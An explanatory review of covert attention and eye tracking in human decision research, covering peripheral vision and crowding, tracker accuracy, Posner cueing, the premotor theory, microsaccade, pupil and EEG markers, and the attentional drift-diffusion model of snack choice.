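# Covert attention and gaze in human decisions: what eye tracking can and cannot reveal

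## Looking, attending and seeing out of the corner of the eye

Covert attention is attention to a place other than the point of gaze, without an eye movement. In overt attention, a person attends to a place by pointing the eyes at it. The difference matters when researchers use eye movements to study how people decide, because an eye tracker measures only where the eyes point.

Suppose a shopper rests her eyes on a bag of crisps while also taking in the chocolate bar beside it, including its size, the colour of its wrapper and the fact that it is a brand she likes. She then buys the chocolate. An eye tracker would record her looking at the crisps, so an analyst who treats that record as a list of what she considered will leave the chocolate out or give it too little weight. *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases* describes a similar situation in the laboratory. Fifty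 adults chose between two foods on screen "shelves", in one condition with both foods visible and in the other with each food visible only while they looked at its shelf. Showing both foods halved the bias towards whichever one people were looking at.

### What the eye can make out away from the point of gaze

How much of the chocolate bar the shopper can take in depends first on the anatomy of the eye. Cones, the receptors that give colour and fine detail, are densest in the fovea, a spot about 0.3 mm across at the centre of the retina. *Quantifying gaze and mouse interactions on spatial visual interfaces* (Demšar and Çöltekin, 2017) gives the fovea the central 2° of the visual field, roughly a thumb's width at arm's length, and the parafovea the surrounding area out to 5°. (On a screen 60 cm away, one degree covers about one centimetre.) The paper uses "peripheral vision" only for what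 lies beyond the parafovea. Many vision scientists use the term for all sight outside the fovea, which is the more useful definition for studying gaze. Peripheral vision in this broader sense covers 99% of the visual field, according to *Challenges to pooling models of crowding*.

Accounts differ on how steeply sharpness falls. *Exogeneous Spatial Cueing beyond the Near Periphery* calls the decline dramatic and puts resolution at 20° from the fovea at a tenth of its central value. Strasburger (2020), in *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision*, thinks that textbooks overdraw it. Many of them reprint a chart whose letters grow towards the edges, to show how large a letter must be for people to read it there. The chart's maker had enlarged every letter tenfold for visibility, and readers take the sizes literally. The disagreement is more about tone than about numbers, since the smallest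 detail a person can resolve grows in a straight line with distance from the point of gaze:

s(E) = s₀ × (1 + E / E₂)

Here E is the distance from the point of gaze in degrees, s₀ is the size of the smallest visible detail at the centre, and E₂ is the distance at which that size doubles. Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues (2023), in *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, cite 2.72° as E₂ for sharpness. With that value, the smallest visible detail is 2.8 times its central size at 5° and about 8 times at 20°. A snack packet ten centimetres from the point of gaze is far larger than the smallest detail visible there.

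Crowding, the failure to recognise an object because of the clutter around it, is a greater limitation. In Strasburger's drawings of ducks, a viewer who looks about 4° to one side can tell which way a lone duck faces, but cannot recognise the same duck, at the same size and distance, when other ducks surround it. According to Rosenholtz's *Visual Attention in Crisis*, people may see the letters of a crowded word in the wrong order, or see a jumble of shapes with parts from several letters. The formula above also describes the spacing an object needs to avoid crowding, but with an E₂ of only 0.45°, so at 5° the necessary spacing is 12 times its central value.

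The rule of thumb sets this spacing at half the distance from the point of gaze. Kurzawski and colleagues, after correcting for differences in method, get an average closer to 0.3 across five modern studies. By their figure, ten centimetres from where the shopper is looking, details less than about three centimetres apart run together. She can make out the wrapper's colour, its shape and perhaps a large logo that stands alone, but she can't read the ingredients or, most likely, the price. Even so, Rosenholtz's model of peripheral vision, which keeps only statistical summaries of each patch of the scene, preserves enough from one glance at a photograph to identify a street, people waiting and probably a bus stop.

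People have to move their eyes to see detail, and in a busy scene they do so about three times a second. Each movement, called a saccade, takes 20 to 180 milliseconds, according to Demšar and Çöltekin. The brain programs it in advance and cannot correct it midway, and the person sees very little while it lasts. Between saccades, the eye stays almost still for 80 to 400 milliseconds, in pauses called fixations. Fixations cover little of a scene. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) shows the fixations of someone making a peanut butter sandwich. Nearly all land on the jar, the knife, the bread or the hands, and large parts of the surroundings are never fixated.

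### What an eye tracker records

A typical laboratory tracker lights the eye with infrared, films it, and works out the angle of gaze from the pupil and the reflection off the cornea. Its raw output is a list of samples, often a thousand or more per second, each giving a time and a position on the screen. Software has to construct fixations from these samples. Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues (2026), in *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading*, describe a typical procedure. The program uses the speed of the gaze to pick out saccades and treats the stretches between them as fixations. It merges fixations shorter than 80 milliseconds into close neighbours, then discards the remaining very short ones and any that last more than a second. Finally, it assigns each fixation to a word and adds up the durations. In a choice experiment, the experimenter draws boxes around the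 options, and the total fixation time in each box is its dwell time.

Dwell time is therefore computed from gaze samples and depends on their quality. Serrano-Carot and colleagues recorded 42 readers simultaneously with a laboratory tracker and a webcam, then thinned out the laboratory data to match the webcam's sampling rate. The same software found 43,796 fixations in one recording and 32,868 in the other. For rare words, average viewing time was 342 milliseconds in the laboratory tracker's data and 559 in the webcam's. Readers appeared to skip 18% of those words on a first pass according to the laboratory tracker, and 53% according to the webcam.

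An eye tracker's accuracy is how far the recorded gaze position lies from the true one, and its precision is how closely repeated measurements agree. Published accuracy figures for webcams should be read with care because developers often test their own products. Kaduk, Goeke and colleagues (2023), in *Webcam eye tracking close to laboratory standards*, built the tracker they assessed, which belongs to the online platform Labvanced. They found that its error was about half a degree larger than that of a laboratory tracker running alongside it. *Deep learning models for webcam eye tracking in online experiments* compares three other webcam methods with published laboratory results. Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis (2026), in *Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking*, tested the 2016 version of WebGazer, free software that runs in a web browser, on 20 people and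 found that it performed far worse than its developers had reported.

| Tracker | Average error | Same error on a screen 60 cm away | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyeLink Portable Duo (laboratory) | 0.44–0.50° | about 0.5 cm | Serrano-Carot and colleagues |
| Labvanced (webcam) | 1.4° | 1.5 cm | Kaduk and colleagues |
| Three deep-learning methods (webcam) | 2.4–3.7° | 2.6–3.9 cm | *Deep learning models for webcam eye tracking in online experiments* |
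| WebGazer, developers' figure | 4.17° | 4.4 cm | Serrano-Carot and colleagues |
| WebGazer, 2016 version, by number of calibration and test points | 10.3–13.6° | 11–14.5 cm | Psarra and colleagues |

Whether such errors matter depends on what is on the screen. With two snacks ten centimetres apart, every tracker in the table except the last would usually show which one the person was looking at. Text requires more accuracy. Serrano-Carot and colleagues calculate that in ordinary 20-point type, an error of 4.17° puts the recorded gaze more than 12 letters from the true spot, which is often two words away.

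### Attention without looking

Even a perfect eye tracker would miss the shift of attention that Hermann von Helmholtz observed in the nineteenth century. *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search* (MacInnes, Jóhannesson and colleagues, 2020) describes how he sat in a darkened room with his eyes fixed on a small pinhole, the only thing visible, and chose in advance a region away from it to attend to. A brief flash then lit the room. Without moving his eyes from the pinhole, he could recognise letters in the chosen region, while letters elsewhere were a blur.

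The psychologist Michael Posner turned this kind of self-observation into a measurement. One trial of the cueing task he described in 1980 runs as follows.

1. The participant looks at a mark in the centre of a screen, with an empty box on either side.
2. A cue appears. It may be an arrow at the centre, which the participant has to interpret, or a flicker at one of the boxes, which draws attention whether the participant likes it or not.
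3. A moment later a target, usually a simple shape, appears in one of the boxes.
4. The participant presses a key on detecting it, with the eyes still on the central mark.

In Posner's original studies, the cue indicated the correct box on 80% of trials and the wrong one on 20%, so following it helped. Neutral trials, with a double-headed arrow for instance, provide a baseline. People respond faster than the baseline after a correct cue and slower after a wrong one. The first difference measures how much it helps to have attention in the right place, and the second how much it hurts to have it in the wrong place. People typically need about 200 milliseconds to bring their eyes to a new place, most of it before the eyes start to move. Experimenters usually fit the cue and the target into less time than that, so the eyes cannot get there first. The design is useful because the target falls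 on the same part of the retina after a correct cue as after a wrong one, so sharpness and crowding are equal and only the cue differs.

The cue might instead speed responses without making either box look clearer. Because it is right four times in five, someone could merely lean towards the likelier box and be quicker there. More generally, Rosenholtz would not credit attention with any effect that follows from the best statistical use of the available evidence. The dispute matters little for interpreting gaze records, because on either reading people give one box more weight than the other while looking at neither.

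Instruments can now follow such a shift of attention as it happens. In *Imaging the spatiotemporal dynamics of covert attention with a pupillometric probing paradigm*, Naber, Savva and colleagues (2026) estimate that covert attention moved more than 10° and arrived roughly 280 milliseconds after the cue. Gaze meanwhile drifted less than 0.3°, which is below the average error of a good laboratory eye tracker.

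This research still needs eye trackers because people who agree to hold their gaze steady don't always manage it. Kurzawski and colleagues measured crowding in 100 people without checking their gaze, and in 50 others with a tracker that started each trial only after steady fixation. The first group seemed to have much less crowding. They needed a letter spacing of 0.12 times the distance from the point of gaze, compared with 0.20 in the second group (both before correction for method). Most likely, some people in the first group peeked at where they expected the letters to appear.

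### Peripheral sight, memory and awareness

Covert attention is easy to confuse with peripheral vision. The shopper can see the chocolate bar at the edge of her vision without selecting it for further thought. Rosenholtz, who banned the word "attention" in her laboratory for a year to force more exact descriptions, argues that vision science has often confused the two. People are slow to find a T among Ls, and the classic explanation was that they must attend to the letters one at a time. Her model of peripheral vision doesn't include attention, yet it predicts the same difficulty because a crowded T and a crowded L look alike. Some colleagues who reject her talk of a crisis in the field accept that at least part of the search evidence has this flaw. Similarly, a shopper who makes no use of the item beside her point of gaze may have ignored it or been unable to make it out. To tell which,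 an experimenter has to keep the display and the gaze constant and vary only the reason to attend, as Posner did.

Memory can produce the same log. If the shopper looked at the chocolate two seconds ago, its appeal can enter the comparison while her eyes are on the crisps, without any help from peripheral sight. People carry over only about three or four objects, in abstract form, from one fixation to the next, according to Beatson and colleagues, but two snacks are within that limit. A gaze-contingent display, which shows an item only while the viewer looks at it, removes peripheral sight of the other item but leaves memory in place, so the food experiment compared such a display with an ordinary one. The comparison isolates what people gain from seeing the other food, but it does not show how much of that gain required covert attention to it.

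People sometimes look straight at an object and fail to notice it because their attention is on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making* treats it as a complication for any model that uses fixations to infer what information a person used. Asking people what they saw is a poor substitute. In one experiment that Beatson and colleagues review, participants judged the tilt of a striped patch in their peripheral vision. When they were wrong, they were more confident if other patches crowded it, even though crowding made the evidence worse. Beatson and colleagues object that the experimenters did not test central vision for comparison, so the overconfidence may not be specific to peripheral vision. Either way, the result casts doubt on self-reports. To learn whether an option influenced people who didn't look at it, experimenters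 do better to change that option and see whether choices change with it.

### From gaze records to a standard for machines

Researchers also use gaze records to judge explanations of what machines do. They record where people look in an image or text, turn the result into a heat map (a gaze map), and compare it with an attribution map, a heat map of the parts of an input said to have driven a model's output. They count a close match in the explanation's favour. The tracking error described above can affect this work too. Serrano-Carot and colleagues describe a collection of 600 recordings of people reading, made with WebGazer, and according to Psarra and colleagues, other researchers have already used it in work with language models. Judging an explanation from a gaze record requires four premises.

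1. The tracker shows where the eyes point. A good laboratory tracker does so to within about half a degree, and a webcam to within anything from 1.4° to more than 10°.
2. The eyes point where attention is. Helmholtz and Posner showed that the two can come apart when a person holds the eyes still on purpose. How often they do so when people look around freely is a further question.
3. What a person attends to is what shapes the choice. Some choice models rely on this when they enter a fixated attribute as used and an unfixated one as ignored. It would fail if people looked at things that made no difference to them, or looked longer at an option because they had already settled on it.
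4. What shapes a human choice is a proper standard for a machine's explanation. A person and a model can reach the same answer from different parts of the same image, and an explanation that highlighted the person's parts would then be wrong about the model.

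## How far the direction of gaze shows where attention is

Helmholtz and Posner separated attention from gaze by having people hold their eyes still. Shoppers are free to move their eyes, and presumably they mostly look at whatever interests them. Experiments also support this assumption, because they show that attention and gaze are closely tied at the moment the eyes move.

### Attention reaches the target before the eyes

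In a typical experiment, a participant prepares to look at a spot, and just before the eyes move, a small shape flashes there or somewhere else. People identify the shape best when it appears where they are about to look. According to *The spread of presaccadic attention depends on the spatial configuration*, this benefit is strong in the last 150 milliseconds before the eyes move. Casteau and Smith (2019), in *Associations and Dissociations between Oculomotor Readiness and Covert Attention*, add that it occurs even when people expect the shape on the opposite side. Healthy people apparently can't look somewhere on purpose without attending to it first. So when a tracker shows the shopper's eyes landing on the crisps, an analyst can be fairly confident that she was attending to the crisps when her eyes started to move.

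If attention starts to move 150 milliseconds before the eyes do, it is already partly on the next item for up to half of a 300-millisecond fixation, but the whole fixation counts as dwell time on the current item. Over a long sequence the error largely evens out, because each item's dwell time also leaves out the attention it received before the eyes arrived. The error matters more when an analyst wants to know which option a person was attending to at a particular moment, such as the moment of decision.

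Saccades also tend to stop a little short of their targets. Deubel and Schneider used this tendency to show that attention goes to where a person means to look, not where the eyes land. Later experiments trained people's eyes to land away from the target, and some found a perceptual benefit at both the target and the landing point. On a crowded shelf, an eye tracker may therefore record gaze on the item next to the one the person meant to look at.

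### Is covert attention a saccade that never happens?

Rizzolatti and colleagues proposed the premotor theory of attention to explain the link between attention and eye movements. It holds that covert attention is an eye movement that a person plans but does not carry out. Casteau and Smith spell out the strict version, in which programming a saccade is both necessary and sufficient for shifting covert attention. If that were right, a shopper who covertly attended to the chocolate would be planning to look at it, and she would often do so a moment later.

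Covert shifts of attention and saccades activate much the same brain areas, including the frontal eye fields, which help to control eye movements. When experimenters stimulated cells there in monkeys with an electric current, the monkeys' eyes jumped in a fixed direction. A current too weak to move the eyes still made the monkeys better at telling stimuli apart while they looked straight ahead.

Further evidence comes from people with impaired eye movements. Patients with a palsy of the sixth cranial nerve, which turns the eye outwards, could not shift attention covertly while using the affected eye, but could with the other. Craighero, Nascimben and Fadiga imitated this condition in healthy volunteers by having them do a version of Posner's task with the eye already turned 40° outwards. The cue was right 70% of the time, but it helped less on the side towards which the eye could turn no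 further, even though the volunteers saw just as sharply there.

The theory has trouble explaining eye movements that people plan but don't make. Klein, who had proposed an early version of it, asked participants to prepare a saccade to the left or right. On most trials an asterisk told them to go, and they moved their eyes sooner when it appeared on the prepared side. On occasional trials they had to cancel the saccade and press a key when they saw a probe. They pressed no faster when the probe was on the prepared side, so preparing the saccade had sped up the eye movement without shifting attention. Other researchers got the same result by asking people which of two flashes came first, and by telling people to stop a saccade they had already begun to program.

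*On the link between attentional search and the oculomotor system* describes a person born with paralysed eyes who could not make saccades but could still direct attention voluntarily. This patient lacked the reflexive shifts of attention that a sudden flicker sets off. Other researchers have reported the same pattern in two more eye-movement disorders. These studies are small, and their results are hard to reconcile with those from the sixth-nerve patients, whose voluntary attention did suffer. Another patient, known as O.K., made accurate saccades to his left and saw better at their targets just beforehand, but could not attend to the same places with his eyes still.

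Casteau and Smith conclude that the premotor theory is false for voluntary attention but may still be true for reflexive attention. This seems the best reading, with the caution that Smith also worked on the study of the person with paralysed eyes. The brain evidence is inconclusive because the frontal eye fields contain both cells that select visual targets and cells that drive the eyes, and a stimulating current may reach both. *Inter-individual variability (but intra-individual stability) of overt versus covert rehearsal strategies* outlines a looser alternative, in which a single act of selection starts both the sharper processing of an object and the preparation of a movement towards it. This would explain why attention and gaze usually move together and why a person can still hold back one of them.

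### Attention and the next eye movement in a hurried choice

Most of these experiments required people to keep their eyes still for a long time, which gave them time to suppress any urge to look. Goldstein, Stanford and Salinas (2024), in *Coupling of saccade plans to endogenous attention during urgent choices*, removed that time. Their 18 participants looked at a central spot, and when it vanished they had to look left or right within 450 milliseconds. The instruction, which often came late, was a coloured disc on one side, with a grey disc on the other. One colour meant they should look at the coloured disc, and another meant they should look at the grey one. The grey disc was uninformative, so participants had good reason to attend to the coloured one, and they knew where it would appear because it stayed on the same side for 150 trials in a row.

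Many eye movements started too early for the colour to affect them, so they were guesses. Of the 18 people, 15 guessed more often towards the disc they were attending to. The bias was small, with about 56% of some 16,000 guesses going towards that disc.

For the later, informed movements, Goldstein and colleagues measured how long the colour had to be visible before people chose correctly. Among the 11 participants with clear enough data, accuracy was halfway through its rise after 167 milliseconds when they had to look at the coloured disc and after 202 milliseconds when they had to look away from it. The difference was about 30 milliseconds across several analyses. Reversing a fully committed eye movement can take up to 100 milliseconds, so the researchers call the coupling weak.

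Goldstein and colleagues inferred where attention was from the fact that only one disc was useful, rather than measuring it directly. Some of the 30 milliseconds may also come from the instruction, since working out "the other one" could take an extra step. That objection doesn't apply to the guesses, because people made them before the colour could register. In *Paying attention*, a commentary on the experiment, Poth (2024) points out that people knew both possible movements in advance, and leaves open what happens in more natural situations, where they can't plan that way.

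The result suggests that a shopper who has covertly attended to the chocolate is slightly more likely to look at it next, but may easily look elsewhere. The lack of a fixation is therefore poor evidence that she ignored it.

In the same experiment, when one disc was much brighter, many people's eyes went to it if their eyes moved about 100 milliseconds after it appeared, whatever the instruction. By 150 milliseconds, this effect had mostly disappeared. Voluntary attention does not necessarily follow such a glance. In a study of electrical brain activity that Casteau and Smith review, people attended to their target even on trials when a conspicuous distractor had drawn their eyes away.

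### Looking without noticing

People can also fail to notice something in plain view. In Mack and Rock's experiments on inattentional blindness, which Rosenholtz discusses, observers judged the lengths of two crossing lines. The experimenters then showed an unexpected item with the lines and asked observers whether they had noticed it. A quarter had missed it, even though it was conspicuous. Poor eyesight is an unlikely explanation, because once observers knew there might be a second item, they could to some extent judge the lines and report the item too.

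The line task probably kept people looking at the centre of the cross, so the missed item may not have been exactly at the point of gaze. Patients with neglect, who overlook things on one side after brain damage, provide a closer test of looking without seeing. In a study by Ladavas that Casteau and Smith review, patients moved their eyes toward targets on the neglected side on 45% of trials but reported the target on only about half of those. When their eyes did not move, they reported 4% of targets. Gaze was thus a useful but unreliable clue to detection. Casteau and Smith warn that some of the eye movements may have fallen short of the target.

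*Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) describes crashes in which a driver at a junction looks but fails to see an approaching motorcycle, and pulls out in front of it. The driver may have been inattentive, or may have missed the motorcycle because of the limits of peripheral vision, since a distant motorcycle is small and blends into the signposts and trees around it. Crash reports can't distinguish between these explanations.

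How likely people are to miss something in front of them depends heavily on whether it is relevant to their task. When experimenters altered traffic scenes, drivers missed changes to trees and buildings more often than changes to vehicles and signs. Rosenholtz makes a similar point about inattentional blindness, which she thinks is unsurprising because people do better at a task when they know they have it. A shopper comparing two snacks knows that both matter, so she is unlikely to look straight at one and miss it. She could more easily look at a packet without taking in the nutrition label, or while thinking about something else.

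A person who fails to notice something may still have perceived it. In some studies, walkers steered around an unexpected obstacle that they could not report. So an item that a person cannot recall seeing may still have affected what she did.

### How much of this is attention at all?

All of these findings depend on distinguishing attention from eyesight. Rosenholtz argues that vision scientists often confuse the two, and not only in the search for a T among Ls. Researchers had two standard ways to test whether a task needs attention. They could see whether people found the target quickly among many other items, or whether people could do the task in peripheral vision while busy with another task in the centre. The two methods give conflicting results for many tasks, which is puzzling if both measure attention. Rosenholtz argues that both largely measure how well people can do the task with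 peripheral vision, and that the results differ because search displays are usually more cluttered.

She applies similar reasoning to the claim that attention spreads through whole objects. In the standard experiment, a cue marks one end of a bar, and the target appears there on 75 to 80% of trials. Otherwise it appears either at the bar's other end or equally far away on a second bar. The evidence for spreading is that people respond 10 to 20 milliseconds faster to a target at the other end of the cued bar than to one on the second bar. But the cue was usually right, which gave people a reason to glance at the cued end, and most of these experiments used no eye tracker to check whether they did. For someone looking at the cued end, only blank space lies between the eye and a target on the same bar, while the edges of both bars lie between the eye and a target on the other. If people glanced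 there on even a small share of trials, crowding from those edges could produce the whole effect.

Drivers can notice things away from where they are looking, and eye tracking alone would not show this. In *Effects of an Active Visuomotor Steering Task on Covert Attention*, Tuhkanen, Pekkanen and colleagues (2019) had people steer along a winding road in a driving simulator while keeping their gaze inside a circle on the road. Every two seconds, letter-like shapes appeared for half a second at four places 7.5° from the circle. Drivers detected between 73% and 87% of the targets, depending on the place and the stretch of road, with very few false alarms.

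In bends, drivers did worse than in a control task without steering, and Tuhkanen and colleagues conclude that driving had affected the drivers' ability to spread covert attention. But the control task also removed the picture of the road, which left less clutter around the shapes. On Rosenholtz's account, that alone could have made them easier to see.

The journal that published Rosenholtz's article printed about thirty commentaries on it. *Attention is doing just fine! Just don't take it too seriously* (2025) argues that there is no crisis, because "attention" has served well as a loose concept and insisting on one definition can mislead researchers. Another objection is that she leaves out careful experiments that manipulated attention and tested its effects at different distances from the point of gaze. Some commentators agree that there is a crisis but think her remedy doesn't go far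 enough, and want the field to give up its artificial subdivisions. Others would treat attention as the result of many constraints on seeing and acting, not as a cause.

The objection about careful work is fair, and it limits how far Rosenholtz's argument applies. Peripheral vision can't explain the effect of the cue in Posner's task, as long as the eyes stay still. Rosenholtz herself says that something like attention is still needed to explain some effects, including inattentional blindness and the drop in performance when people do two things at once. Her argument and the standard view support similar conclusions about gaze records. She expects eye trackers to reveal less about attention than researchers had thought, because people take in so much of a scene from wherever they are looking.

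### Other signals of covert attention

Because gaze can miss covert attention, researchers also use other methods to detect it, mainly flashing letters for people to report and measuring tiny eye movements, pupil size, and electrical activity at the scalp.

**Microsaccades** are small, jerky eye movements that occur two or three times a second while a person holds a fixation. Most cover less than a degree or two. Liu, Kong and van Ede (2025), in *Microsaccades strongly modulate but do not directly cause the EEG N2pc marker*, recorded them in 23 people who kept their eyes on the centre of a screen with an object 5° to either side. A colour cue indicated which object to attend to. Between 150 and 400 milliseconds after the cue, people made a microsaccade towards the attended side on 37.5% of trials, away from it on 23.9%, and none on the remaining 38.6%. On trials with a microsaccade, its direction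 would therefore have correctly predicted the attended side about 61% of the time.

Microsaccade direction also indicates attention in a less rigid task. Ryan, Keane and Wallis (2019), in *Microsaccades and covert attention*, asked 16 students to look at the middle of a screen while keeping two drifting lines centred, one on each side, for 30 seconds at a time. The direction of a student's latest microsaccade was related to the side of their next key press, but not to whether that key press was correct.

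In both experiments, microsaccades showed only which side attention was on, not its exact position. They would be even harder to use in a free choice, because people make only two or three a second and many ordinary fixations are too short to contain one. In Liu and colleagues' data, the bias in microsaccades towards the attended side took about 160 milliseconds to appear, and by then a shopper's eyes may be about to move on.

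**Pupil responses** can show the position a person is attending to, as well as the side. The pupil contracts briefly after a sudden flash, and contracts more if the flash falls where the person is attending. Naber and colleagues used this effect to build their maps of covert attention in three experiments with 34, 33 and 27 observers. In the first, observers looked at a central dot surrounded by four circles, each 8° away. A gap opened in one circle, pointing to the circle they should attend to next. Within the following 400 milliseconds, a patterned patch 3° across flashed for a tenth of a second somewhere around the two circles. The observers ignored it and identified a character that appeared in the second circle.

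Each trial gives a reading for one place at one moment, so sessions ran to 1,250 trials. Naber and colleagues averaged the readings into maps with points 1.1° to 1.3° wide. The maps divide the 400 milliseconds into at most five periods, or eight in the third experiment, which tested positions along a single line. They suggest that attention leaves the cue after about 120 milliseconds, well before it reaches the target, but the researchers estimated these times by eye and call them rough. The maps are also less detailed than the size of their points implies, because each flash was more than twice as wide as a point.

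The maps show where attention was on average, not on a given trial. Observers identified the character correctly on 85 to 89% of trials, and the researchers excluded the rest on the assumption that attention had been elsewhere. This accuracy indicates whether people did the task, but it does not measure how often a single pupil response would locate attention correctly.

A free choice would spoil the method. Naber and colleagues looked for the peak of the pupil's contraction up to 1.75 seconds after the flash, and a person looking around freely makes about five saccades in that time. The researchers also had to match the brightness of the other items to the background, which nobody can do with real packets. Pupils respond more strongly to anything near the point of gaze. The researchers had to subtract this effect, which dominated the raw maps, but it would have no fixed pattern if the eyes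 were moving. The flashes may also draw attention themselves, which Naber and colleagues suspect slowed the shifts they measured.

Electrical brain signals have the finest timing. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp. About 200 milliseconds after a person receives a cue to attend to one side, the voltage at the back of the head becomes more negative on the opposite side, a difference called the N2pc. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, it lasted from 162 to 323 milliseconds after the cue. A slower marker, the balance of brain waves at 8 to 12 cycles per second between the two sides of the head, was clear from about 400 to 800 milliseconds. In that experiment, both markers distinguished only left from right, and both came from averages over many trials.

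Even when people kept their eyes nominally still, the N2pc varied with their microsaccades. It was clearest when they made a microsaccade towards the attended object, less than half as large when they made none, and undetectable when they made one in the opposite direction. In that last case people still answered accurately, and the slower brain-wave marker showed that they had shifted attention, so a missing N2pc does not prove that attention stayed in place. The microsaccades did not produce the N2pc directly, since its timing followed the cue and not the eye movement. Liu and colleagues favour the view that a common process influences both the N2pc and microsaccades, much as in the looser alternative to the premotor theory.

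Larger eye movements make covert attention even harder to detect in electrical recordings of the brain. The eye produces a voltage, so turning it disturbs the recording, and each new view triggers its own response in the brain's visual areas. Several studies that Naber and colleagues cite also found that the usual electrical signs of covert attention are mostly absent just before a saccade, when attention is certainly shifting. In a free choice, no cue marks the start of a shift, and the options may not lie to the left and right of where the person is looking. Researchers who study such choices therefore mostly record gaze alone, and build their assumptions about attention into the model they use to interpret it.

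## The model of choice that treats gaze as attention

For most of its history, decision research relied on choices alone. Researchers offered people gambles, noted which ones they took, and inferred a rule that would produce those choices. *Process-tracing methods in decision making* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers then began to record what people do before they choose. Some asked people to think aloud, which has had limited success in recent decision research. Others recorded which pieces of information people inspected in a grid, but an unusual layout may change how people search. Others recorded eye movements with a camera, which interferes less.

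Inferring what people are thinking about from where they look requires an assumption, which came from research on reading. Just and Carpenter's eye-mind hypothesis of 1980 holds that where a person looks may indicate what the mind is processing, and that how long they look indicates how long the processing takes. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* warns against applying this too directly. People may look longer at one picture than another because it takes more mental work, or because they like the flowers in it.

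The practice spread anyway as trackers became cheaper and their data easier to analyse. In *Time to pay attention to attention*, Mormann, Griffiths and colleagues (2020) call a record of fixations and saccades an "attention trace". *Eye Movements in Strategic Choice* lists assumptions that researchers had made when they studied people playing economic games, including that the number and length of fixations on a payoff show attention to it, and that people look at a payoff again instead of remembering it.

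### The food-choice experiment

The best-known model of gaze and choice rests on similar assumptions. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel tested it in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (2010). They recruited 39 Caltech students who regularly ate snack foods and asked them not to eat for three hours beforehand. Each student rated how much they would like to eat each of 70 snacks after the experiment, on a scale from −10 to 10. Without telling the student, the researchers removed the snacks rated below zero. They then showed the student 100 pairs of the remaining snacks, with ratings at most five points apart in each pair.

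On each trial, the student looked at the centre of the screen for two seconds. Photographs of two snacks then appeared, one on the left and one on the right, and the student pressed a key to choose, with no time limit. At the end of the experiment, the student ate the snack chosen on one randomly selected trial. An eye tracker recorded gaze 50 times a second. In the analysis, a "fixation" is in effect a whole look at one snack, which may include several pauses of the eyes.

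Students chose the higher-rated snack 78% of the time. For a given difference in ratings, they were more likely to choose the snack they had looked at last, an effect called the last-fixation bias. They also tended to choose the snack they had looked at for longer in total, even after the researchers had subtracted the effect of the ratings. In *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) aligned the same recordings to the key press and found that the probability of looking at the snack about to be chosen rose gradually beforehand. Researchers call this pattern the gaze cascade.

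The data showed little sign that people simply look longer at what they like. The first look went to the better snack no more often than chance. Later looks, apart from the last, did not reliably vary in length with the rating of the snack in view. But they lasted about 11 milliseconds longer for each point by which that snack was rated above the other, a small effect on looks that lasted several hundred milliseconds.

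Students looked left first 74% of the time, and those who did so more often also chose the left snack more often (a correlation of 0.38). The computer placed the snacks at random, so these students could not have liked the left ones better. However, a general habit of favoring the left might have affected both where they looked and which key they pressed.

### The attentional drift-diffusion model

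Krajbich and colleagues adapted the drift-diffusion model, which researchers had used mainly for perceptual judgments. In that model, a person accumulates noisy evidence for one option over the other until it reaches a bound, and then chooses. The attentional version (aDDM) makes the rate depend on gaze. While the person looks at the left item, the evidence changes in each millisecond according to

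x(t) = x(t−1) + d(V_left − θV_right) + ε(t)

and while the person looks at the right item, according to

x(t) = x(t−1) + d(θV_left − V_right) + ε(t)

The symbols have the following meanings.

- x(t) is the evidence at time t. It starts at 0. If it reaches +1 the person chooses the left item, and if it reaches −1 the right.
- V_left and V_right are the values of the two items, taken from the ratings.
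- d sets how fast value turns into evidence.
- ε(t) is random noise, drawn afresh each millisecond from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
- θ, the discount parameter, lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies the value of the item the person is not looking at.

The model does not explain why people look where they do. The first look goes left or right with a fixed probability, and looks then alternate between the items. Each look's maximum length comes from the recorded data, and the look ends early if the evidence reaches a bound.

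Suppose the shopper rates the crisps on the left at 2 and the chocolate on the right at 3. The table shows the term in brackets for several values of θ. A positive number moves the evidence towards the crisps and a negative one towards the chocolate. The last column gives the share of looking time the crisps would need to draw level with the chocolate.

| θ | Looking at the crisps (2) | Looking at the chocolate (3) | Share of looking time at which the crisps draw level |
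|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | none is enough |
| 0.52 | +0.44 | −1.96 | 82% |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −2 | 80% |
| 0 | +2 | −3 | 60% |

When θ is 1, gaze has no effect and the model reduces to the ordinary drift-diffusion model. When θ is 0.5, the item the shopper isn't looking at counts for half its value. When θ is 0, that item counts for nothing, so the evidence always moves towards the item the shopper is looking at, provided its value is positive.

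Krajbich and colleagues fitted the model to the choices and response times on even-numbered trials, pooled across students. The best fit had d = 0.0002 per millisecond, σ = 0.02 and θ = 0.3, and was significantly better than the best fits with θ fixed at 0 or 1. They then kept d and σ at these values and estimated θ for each student. The average θ was 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 35 of the 39 students had a θ below 1.

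With θ at 0.52, one second of looking at the chocolate moves the evidence 0.39 of the way to its bound, and one second of looking at the crisps moves it 0.09 of the way to theirs. The noise accumulated over a second has a standard deviation of 0.63, which is larger than either movement, so the model, like the students, often picks the worse snack.

The last-fixation bias follows from the equations. Evidence moves towards the item in view unless that item is much worse than the other, so it usually reaches a bound while the person is looking at the item they will choose. With d and σ as above, a θ of 0.3 implies that the direction of the last look changes the probability of choosing the left item by 47 percentage points on average, while a θ of 1 implies no change.

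Krajbich and colleagues tested the fitted model on the odd-numbered trials, which they had not used to fit it. On eight of eleven comparisons, a θ of 0.3 matched the data better than either extreme. On the other three, which concerned the lengths of the first and last looks, a θ of 0 did better.

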